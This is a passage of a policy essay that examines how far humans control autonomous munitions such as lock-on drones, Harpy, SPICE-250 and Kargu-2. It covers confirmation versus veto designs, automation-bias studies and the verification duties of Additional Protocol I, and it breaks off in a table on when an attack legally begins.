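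Britain's Ministry of Defence was asked how a sensor-fused munition in automatic mode would avoid confusing civilian and military targets. It replied that "the targeting process, not the weapon" takes discrimination, proportionality and precautions into account, according to Parallel Parliament. By that reasoning, the pilot in the cyclist example had to allow for new arrivals when locking on. Devitt discusses a child who walks into a targeted building after launch. She writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired acted on the best knowledge they had.

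The claim that the human decided is convincing for a truck on a remote track, but much less so for one in a village street, where anyone could have guessed that somebody might come past. It holds up only if the pilot also checked the area around the truck. For a 40-second gap, that means checking for anyone on foot within 56 metres and any car within about half a kilometre, since they could reach the truck in that time.

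Devitt also suggests that it would be right for a munition to abort by itself if this prevented harm. Recognising the harm is difficult. Bondar told Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a human, but that nobody has solved how to tell a soldier from a civilian. A drone could instead break off its attack whenever anyone came close to the target. That would protect the cyclist, but also every truck with soldiers standing around it, which an army at war is unlikely to accept.

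Surrender is a bigger problem for the claim because the target itself changes. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes Russian soldiers who surrendered to a wheeled drone carrying 138 pounds of explosives. The soldiers held cardboard signs, which drones overhead filmed. The signs could help only because someone might see them in time to stop the attack. A tracker that has locked onto a man will keep following him even if he raises his hands, and after the link fails, no human can see him surrender and stop the attack.

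The pilot decided to attack while the man was still fighting, and no one made a new decision after he stopped. The same can happen when a soldier tries to surrender with a bullet already on its way, and nobody would say that the shooter chose to kill a prisoner. But a rifle bullet usually arrives in about a second or less, whereas 16 seconds is plenty of time to drop a weapon and raise both hands. This seems a good reason to lock onto people only from very close, or not at all, even though jamming would then defeat more of these attacks.

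The claim fails outright if the drone hits something else. Suppose the pilot locks onto the second truck in a line of five, and that truck passes behind some trees for three seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, it moves about 40 metres in that time, so a different truck may come into view where the software expects the target. If the drone follows that truck, the pilot decided to strike but didn't choose what the drone would hit.

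Older trackers lock onto a set of pixels and can lose it when the light changes. Azhnyuk told Kyiv Independent that his company's software can recognise a target as it passes through shadows or treelines. This should mean fewer lost targets, but it doesn't prevent swaps. Software that is better at finding a truck again after an interruption may also be more likely to pick up a different truck that looks the same. Brimstone's radar has a similar limit. It can distinguish a tank from a truck, according to Think Defence, but two trucks of the same model would be much harder to tell apart.

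How much a swap matters depends on what the pilot chose. The swap would stay within that decision if they meant to attack any truck in a military convoy, but not if they wanted only the truck carrying ammunition or if one of the five trucks was civilian.

The longer a munition loses sight of its target, the more likely it is to attack the wrong one. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used its own camera to look for a match. Rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car without the operators intervening. On a busy road with similar cars coming and going, a match would be much weaker evidence that the drone had found the same car.

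A crew that loses track of a target can locate it again, but when a drone locked onto a target loses both the target and its link to the pilot, no person can relocate the target for it. The drone could abandon the attack, and orders could set how long a target may be out of view before the pilot's permission lapses. If the drone instead searches for something similar, it is doing much the same as a drone that chooses its own targets.

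## When the human sets a target type and an area and the munition picks the target

A munition can also search for a target nobody has found yet. People set the type of object to attack and the area to search, then launch it. Unless they have a communications link to the munition, activating it is the last human decision, and they may make it without knowing whether the area contains anything to hit. Armed forces have had weapons like this for decades, mostly for attacking radars. There are now reports of drones searching for and attacking soldiers and fuel tanks in a similar way, but the evidence varies a lot from case to case.

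### How Harpy finds a radar

Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), destroys air-defence radars. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" with over 40 years of operational experience.

Before launch, the operator gives Harpy an area to search and a library of signals from known enemy air-defence radars. According to Sari, Harpy then flies to the area and circles until its seeker picks up a radar signal. The software compares the signal with the library and, if they match, Harpy dives at the source without anyone confirming the target. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack by itself.

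The operator doesn't need to know where the radar is or whether it is on. Crews often turn their radars off because the signal gives away their position, so it helps if the munition can wait. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* advertises missions of up to nine hours. Atherton gave a search time of two and a half hours in the Brookings article, but the nine hours may include the flight to the area.

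The automatic abort probably reflects the limits of the guidance system as much as a wish for restraint, since a seeker that homes in on a signal has nothing to follow once the signal stops. It also means that once Harpy is in the air, the enemy radar crew has more influence over whether it strikes than the people who launched it.

Harpy rarely causes much alarm, because very few civilian objects resemble its targets. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová quotes Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, who points out that a child in the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar. Sari adds that Harpy recognises its targets by their radar signal, which is also what defines the category people told it to attack, so the software has little left to interpret. But a mobile radar parked next to a clinic sends out the same signal as one in a desert, so the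 signal gives no information about the surroundings.

A smaller version, Mini Harpy, also has a camera, and IAI offers it with either a person in the loop or fully autonomous operation. IAI told Janes that the design gives operators control "up to the last moment" and lets them call off an attack at any stage. An army using the same model of munition could therefore make the last human decision at launch on one mission and just before impact on the next.

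### SPICE-250 in normal use, and in Sari's example

SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a range of 100 kilometres, made by another Israeli company, Rafael. In 2019 Rafael announced that the bomb could recognise types of target using deep learning, in which software learns from many examples what an object looks like.

A pilot using SPICE-250 bombs normally selects a target type and assigns a target to each bomb (Valpolini, 2019, *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*), so the bomb doesn't pick its own. The bombs navigate to the area without needing GPS, and each then uses its camera to find its assigned target. It can make the final approach alone or with a person involved. This is closer to a Ukrainian pilot locking onto a truck than to Harpy, although the SPICE-250 pilot may never have seen the target.

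With the longer-range version of the SPICE 250, either the pilot or automated mission planning can set the target type and location for each bomb, according to Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine*. If software writes the plan, human control over the choice of target depends on how well someone checks that plan.

C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) reports that Rafael's representative, Weiss, was asked whether the software would select another target if a bomb couldn't find its assigned one. Weiss replied that this was a matter for "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". Sari notes that Rafael treated automatic selection of a second target as a possible future upgrade.

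Sari uses the bomb as a model for a much wider hypothetical use, in which an operator sends a similar weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. People would choose the target categories and profiles, the certainty needed for a match and the rules for ranking targets. The weapon would find and classify the vehicles, decide which to attack first and track each one until impact.

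The software would have a harder task than Harpy's. It would have to identify targets by their appearance on camera, and a wrecked gun or one on display outside a museum can look very like a working one. Weiss said that recognition is more reliable when the training data better represent the real target. The people who assemble the training data therefore influence what the weapon hits, perhaps years before anyone launches it.

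### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. In 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government used it against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Panel said users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

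The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that drones acting autonomously had killed anyone, though many journalists took the passage to mean that this had happened for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one. One news article that Rešlová reprints says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" in the attacks, but the Panel used that phrase about the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

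Autonomous attacks by the Kargu-2 in Libya are possible but unproven. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Yet STM had advertised onboard machine learning for use against targets including vehicles and people. Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the drones used it. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that people did not necessarily know whether it had been. He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles. Kallenborn pointed out that the drone looks the same in either mode, so witnesses could hardly tell which one it was using.

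New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported on 10 June that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry had described a test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front and killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their communications link and then searched for targets using onboard AI. It places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024.

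People set the area, the number of drones and the launch time in advance, but they hardly limited the type of target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker behind the account: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." With an instruction like that, protecting civilians depends almost entirely on how well the crew chose the area and whether they knew that only soldiers were in it.

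The claim is based on Kokhanovskyy's statement. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and it conflicts with Ukraine's official position that a human must make any decision to strike. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Fedorov's statement makes the earlier test easier to believe, but doesn't confirm that anyone died in it.

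The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in July 2026, is stronger because investigators had hardware to examine. Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that they had read the drone's unencrypted computer and found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognise and attack. Meduza reports that it was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

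All of this comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from two other drones. But Nvidia, which makes the computer module, confirmed that the photographs showed its product. The drone that killed the three people could probably choose its own final target.

It is much less likely that the drone chose the people it killed. According to Kramer, it hit a wall while still trying to reach the gas station. Its software may therefore never have picked out a propane tank, and an ordinary drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall. The weapon could select its own targets, but the immediate cause of the deaths looks like a navigation error.

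Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." The operators did not select the three people who died, but besides the category they had chosen a particular gas station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a gas station could have expected people to be nearby, whichever tank the software selected.

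### How a 2 per cent error can make a quarter of matches wrong

Suppose a munition searches an area containing 4 military and 60 civilian vehicles. It has a 90 per cent chance of matching each military vehicle to its target profile and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly matching each civilian one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low error rate can be misleading. On average there will be:

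*4 × 0.90 = 3.6 true matches*

*60 × 0.02 = 1.2 false matches*

Of the 4.8 matches, 1.2, or a quarter, are wrong. If another 60 civilian vehicles pass through during the search, the number of false matches doubles to 2.4 and their share rises to 40 per cent. The software is as good as before, but it has scanned more vehicles that it could mistake for a target.

The same calculation shows what different limits would achieve:

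| Situation | True matches | False matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 military, 60 civilian vehicles | 3.6 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 60 more civilian vehicles pass through | 3.6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Smaller area with only 15 civilian vehicles | 3.6 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Stricter matching (70% true, 0.5% false) | 2.8 | 0.3 | 10% |
| The military vehicles have left | 0 | 1.2 | 100% |

A smaller area helps only if it leaves out a larger proportion of the civilian vehicles than of the military ones. In the table, the smaller area includes all four military vehicles and excludes three quarters of the civilian traffic. Drawing that boundary takes good intelligence, and a crew that has it might be able to pick out the vehicles individually. Halving the area without such intelligence would, on average, halve both the military and civilian matches and leave the civilian share unchanged.

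A time limit reduces the number of civilian vehicles that pass in front of the camera. If 60 more civilian vehicles arrive every hour while the military vehicles stay put, half of all matches will be wrong after two hours. The limit also guards against the worst case in the table, in which the munition finds no military vehicles and keeps searching, so it has more chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. In that case, the chance of at least one false match is about 70 per cent with 60 civilian vehicles and about 91 per cent with 120.

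Limiting the type of target changes the error rates. In the table, stricter matching cuts the share of wrong matches to 10 per cent, but the munition also misses more of the vehicles it is meant to find. Harpy largely avoids this trade-off because few civilian objects give off a signal like an air-defence radar's. The risk of wrong matches is greatest when the targets are people. If software can't tell a soldier from a civilian, it will match both equally often. With 4 soldiers and 60 civilians, a 90 per cent chance of a match would produce 3.6 true matches and 54 false ones, so 94 per cent of the matches would be wrong. Better cameras would not help much, and the only real protection would be to search where there are no civilians.

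In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC called for limits on autonomous weapons' types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use, and for keeping them away from civilians. It also wanted to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC thought its proposals matched military practice at the time, when armed forces mostly used these weapons against certain military objects, for short periods and in places without civilians. A swarm ordered to destroy everything near Bakhmut would not fit that practice, nor would a drone searching for propane tanks in a city.

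The 70 and 91 per cent figures are optimistic in assuming that the chance of a mistake with one vehicle is independent of the others, because mistakes tend to come in groups. If soldiers drive the same model of pickup as local farmers, the software may also match nearly every farmer's pickup to the target type. An average error rate from tests elsewhere would then be of little use to the person about to launch.

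### Is activation the decision to strike?

The person who activates one of these weapons seems to have decided to strike, because no one makes a decision afterwards and the person knows that the weapon will attack whatever matches its profile. People usually think of landmines the same way, since the soldier who buries a mine is responsible for setting it even if it explodes months later.

Amended Protocol II, the treaty rules on mines, defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground that goes off when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. Sari quotes researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute who suggest that, if the triggering act is what counts, activating an autonomous weapon is "probably most similar to the placement of a mine". But Sari thinks people who equate the two overlook crucial differences. A mine stays in place until something sets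 it off, whereas Harpy searches an area and compares what it finds with a library.

The difference between a mine and a searching munition such as Harpy is partly one of degree. An anti-tank mine that needs the weight of a vehicle to explode has a crude target profile, which a loaded bus would also fit. A mine stays in one place, so people can fence it off or walk around it, but it may remain dangerous for years. Harpy is far more selective and its flight ends within hours, but it can strike anywhere in a large area. Mines therefore need limits on duration most urgently, while searching munitions depend more on limits on area and target type.

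The mine comparison does show that activation and the point of strike initiation can be far apart. Just as burying a mine doesn't settle who will step on it, launching Harpy doesn't settle which radar it will hit. That is settled only when the software finds a match. The operator has made a rule, such as "attack any radar of these types in this area during this flight". Making that rule is still a serious decision, and the operator can reasonably be held responsible for it, but it isn't the same as deciding to hit a particular radar, such as one next to a clinic.

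How close the rule comes to a decision to strike depends on what the operator knows. If the only radar in the area is an enemy radar on a bare hill, launching Harpy is practically a decision to attack that radar whenever it transmits. In the example with 64 vehicles, an operator who knows the numbers has accepted that about one match in four will be wrong. An operator who has no idea how much civilian traffic there is doesn't know the risk, so they can't have meaningfully accepted it.

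By this test, the launch near Bakhmut was closer to a decision to strike than a launch of Harpy into an unfamiliar area would be. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the people who sent the ten drones had already decided that anyone in the area could die, and the software only determined whom the drones would reach first.

If an operator is watching a Mini Harpy's camera feed over a working link and can still cancel the attack, the last human decision comes after activation, even if the operator ends up doing nothing.

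## When the munition proposes and the human confirms or vetoes

Some munitions find a possible target by themselves, then show an operator a picture or symbol of it before they strike. Depending on the design, the munition attacks only if the operator confirms, or it attacks unless the operator vetoes. The two arrangements may look almost the same on the screen.

### What happens if nobody answers

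Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe both arrangements using one imaginary weapon that detects and classifies objects by itself. If the operator stays passive, the attack stops in the first version and goes ahead in the second. An attentive operator with a working link can get the same result from either. The difference appears when no answer arrives:

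| What happens before the deadline | Confirmation | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| The operator says yes | Strike | Strike |
| The operator says no | No strike | No strike |
| The operator is busy with another screen | No strike | Strike |
| The operator can't make up their mind | No strike | Strike |
| A jammer cuts the link | No strike | Strike |

When the munition needs confirmation, the operator initiates the strike by approving it. If the operator has only a veto, the software initiates the strike when it selects a target, and the last human decision is whether to stop it. If the link fails before the proposal reaches anyone, the last human decision was to activate the munition, perhaps an hour earlier.

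As Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy*, a munition that proposes a strike can be semi-autonomous under the American definitions only if a human must confirm the strike, because the ability to override it is not enough.

If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a munition that needs human confirmation can't strike, while one that strikes unless vetoed can go ahead without human control. A force that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to prefer the veto in the conditions where it is least likely to work.

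A veto still makes sense for some weapons. If a missile is seconds away from a ship and the ship's gun can't fire until a distracted sailor confirms, the whole crew may die. Confirmation makes more sense for attacks on vehicles, because letting a truck escape is usually a much smaller loss than hitting a bus that nobody vetoed in time.

### Three proposals in ten seconds

Suppose, for illustration, that one operator supervises three munitions, and all three propose a target at the same moment. The operator needs 6 seconds to assess each proposal and has 10 seconds to respond. Assessing two would take 12 seconds, so the operator can properly assess only one.

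The other two munitions hold their attacks if the operator must confirm each strike, but both attack if the operator only has a veto. To compare the number of mistakes, suppose this happens four times, making 12 proposals, and a quarter of them are wrong, as in the earlier example of a search among 64 vehicles. The operator assesses four proposals and judges them all correctly. On average, three of those four are real targets and one is a mistake.

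| Arrangement | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Veto | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The operator makes the same four judgements in both cases. Confirmation avoids wrong strikes only if the operator does not confirm the other eight proposals. An operator who has repeatedly seen good targets escape may well start confirming proposals without checking them. The results would then be the same as with the veto, except that the records would show human approval for every strike.

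Extra operators would help, but armies are often using AI to do more targeting with fewer people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the US military's Maven Smart System, software that helps staff identify targets. An American corps using it with 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed over 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking.

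### When is a yes or no a decision?

An operator can press a button without making a decision. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the Geneva talks as saying that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends would be "exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and sets out what their operators need. They have to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and to abort. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, adds that operators need enough time, and warns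 that someone with too little time or information becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

An operator seems to need time, information, an alternative and the authority to refuse. Time is the easiest to measure. The information has to include more than the machine's conclusion, because an operator who sees only a box labelled "tank" can do little more than repeat the label.

An operator who isn't sure about a proposed strike may want to wait, ask a colleague or send the drone round for another look. If the only options are two buttons and a countdown, and the operator is still unsure when time runs out, the strike is called off if the system requires confirmation but goes ahead if it only allows a veto.

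Operators need the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If they must justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, most will learn to approve. Douer and Meyer discuss a related problem, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the power to carry it out.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee the right decision. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

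### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The computer in the American Patriot air-defence system classifies the objects that its radar tracks, so Patriot crews were already responding to a machine's classifications during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion, according to the think tank CNAS (2017). Three aircrew died. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a Patriot system wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

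The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the best public account of what one Patriot crew saw. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without its aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, in accordance with the rules of engagement.

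According to the British inquiry, people decided to launch, so this was closer to confirmation than to a veto. The crew had far longer than the 10 seconds in the example, but much worse information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have.

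The crew had the authority to hold fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and these soldiers believed a missile was about to hit them.

American investigators also criticised how the Army used Patriot. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. An earlier Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

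The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the invasion, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Patriots also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, which is consistent with that figure, since two out of 11 engagements is about 18 per cent.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to deference to the machine. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, and a working transponder alone would have prevented the Tornado's loss. Experiments can separate deference from faulty equipment, but their conditions are much less realistic.

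### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone missions, one with 135 participants from a university and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. Participants were not told that the robot's opinions were random, though its introduction warned that it could make mistakes.

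When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent and from 65 to 41 per cent. They could take as long as they liked to answer, so time pressure cannot explain this. But they lacked information, because they couldn't look at the symbol again and never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

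Changing your mind can be reasonable if you believe your adviser is better at the task, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot well above themselves. Their mistake was to trust a robot whose record they couldn't check. The participants were not a military sample, and the researchers say the task doesn't resemble real military procedures. The study is therefore good evidence that people defer to advice they can't verify, but it is poor evidence of how often soldiers would do so.

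*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, using a task they could partly check themselves. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was highest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most.

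*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), one of two newer studies of American military cadets, had 62 cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months and then make a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

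This suggests that people who are familiar with a robot can still be swayed by its advice, but also that there is nothing special about advice from a machine. There was no correct answer, however, so a cadet who changed their mind may just have heard a good argument. The study also had no group without advice, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their answer anyway.

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

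Both figures are far below those in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare exactly, but being able to check the advice probably explains much of the gap. A clear picture of the target may help a munition's operator more than a few extra seconds with a poor one.

The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups failed to switch to it in about 45 per cent of trials, though this measure doesn't distinguish people who distrusted the algorithm from people who were confident in their first answer.

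### Measuring what the human adds

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model puts a number on how much an operator contributes to the outcome. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object and *X* the operator's choice to attack it or not. The human share is:

*Resp = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H(X)* is how uncertain the operator's choices are overall, and *H(X|Y)* is how uncertain they remain once you know the machine's classification. If you can predict every choice from the classification, the human share is zero.

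Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows its label nine times out of ten, whichever label it is. The operator then attacks half of all objects, so *H(X)* is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

*H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits*

The human share is therefore about 47 per cent. If the operator follows the label 99 times out of 100, it falls to about 8 per cent.

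In the model, an ideal operator's share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since a rational person would mostly follow the more accurate machine.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested this on 60 students, who sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" items by length while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. The predictions were fairly close, except when students who found the task hard worked with an accurate machine. Their measured share of responsibility was 46 per cent, compared with a predicted 12 per cent. They relied too much on themselves and so did worse than the machine would have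 done alone.

A larger human share is therefore not always an improvement. A more basic limitation is that the formula measures how independent the operator's choices are, not how good they are. An operator who flips a coin for every target scores 100 per cent, while one who carefully checks a perfect machine and agrees every time scores zero, even though they would have caught a mistake. The model's predictions rule out coin flipping by assuming a rational operator, but scores measured from real behaviour do not rule it out.

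The model gives confirmation and veto the same score because it leaves out time and assumes that the operator always answers. Douer and Meyer infer that the difference between the two is "not always as substantial as commonly perceived". That is reasonable when there is one proposal and an operator who takes the time to answer, but it overlooks the two proposals that nobody assessed in the three-proposal example.

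### Can training, workload limits and better screens restore judgement?

Armies can choose who reviews the proposals, how many that person receives and what the screen shows, so these findings don't prove that human approval is a formality.

There is encouraging evidence that training helps. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Nine of the studies it covers found over-reliance on AI and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice.

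It is less clear that training caused the cadets' advantage. They took the test three years after the civilians and had done better in the practice rounds. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and neither predicted who would follow bad advice. The cadets' advantage may therefore have come from something other than what they had learned about AI.

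The content of training also matters. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had taught them to trust the system and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Bode and Watts call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea". An operator who has seen 500 correct proposals will still find it hard to look closely at the next one. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

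The main argument for workload limits is the time each assessment takes. If each takes 6 seconds, one operator can handle at most ten proposals a minute, and only if they arrive one at a time. Software could hold back each new proposal until the operator has dealt with the previous one, as long as the targets and the munitions can wait.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest designing the screen so that people have to think before they see the machine's advice, or see it only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced over-reliance, but the participants were planning healthy meals rather than approving strikes. A weapon operator could look at an unlabeled image and say what it shows before seeing the software's label.

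This would probably improve the operator's judgement, but it takes time. If it added 5 seconds to each assessment, the operator in the example would need 11 seconds per target and couldn't finish one within the 10-second window. The army would then lose all three targets if strikes required confirmation, while under a veto the munitions would hit all three before the operator had finished assessing any of them.

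## When an attack begins in law and who must verify the target

If a jammer cuts the link to a munition that strikes unless someone vetoes it, nobody can check the target any more, but the law of war still requires somebody to have checked it. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that limits how states may fight, and they apply to "attacks". Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins if the munition searches for its own target, and about how much the person who launches it must know beforehand.

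### Articles 49 and 57

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive, so it covers a missile that protects a ship as well as one that hits a bridge. It doesn't specify when the violence starts. That hardly matters for a rifle shot, but it matters a lot for a munition that circles for two hours before it dives.

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that nothing else in the Protocol protects it. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they may not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must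 be cancelled or suspended. When several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally qualifies by its nature, but a civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front qualifies only by its use, so it may stop being a lawful target as soon as they get out.

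The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but Sari notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that such duties could realistically concern only senior commanders. Most states now take a broader view. Britain's military manual extends the duty from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over the attack. By that test, both Lipa and Bober had to verify the warehouse at Borysivka.

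The duty is to make an effort to verify the target, so an honest mistake after a proper check doesn't break the rule. The negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to *ensure* that every target was military. States disagree about how certain an attacker has to be. According to Sari, Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States wants a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. In the earlier example of a search among 64 vehicles, three in four matches were correct, which might meet Norway's standard but would be hard to call reasonable certainty. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on how bad a misidentification would be.

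Attackers also have to keep checking the target until the attack. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it has moved.

### When does the attack begin?

Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at noon. It reaches its search area at 12:40, matches a radar signal at 14:10 and hits the radar a minute later. The crew has no link to it after launch. Lawyers have proposed several starting points for the attack:

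| The attack begins when | Time in the example | Can the crew still affect the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew activates the weapon | 12:00 | Yes, until launch |
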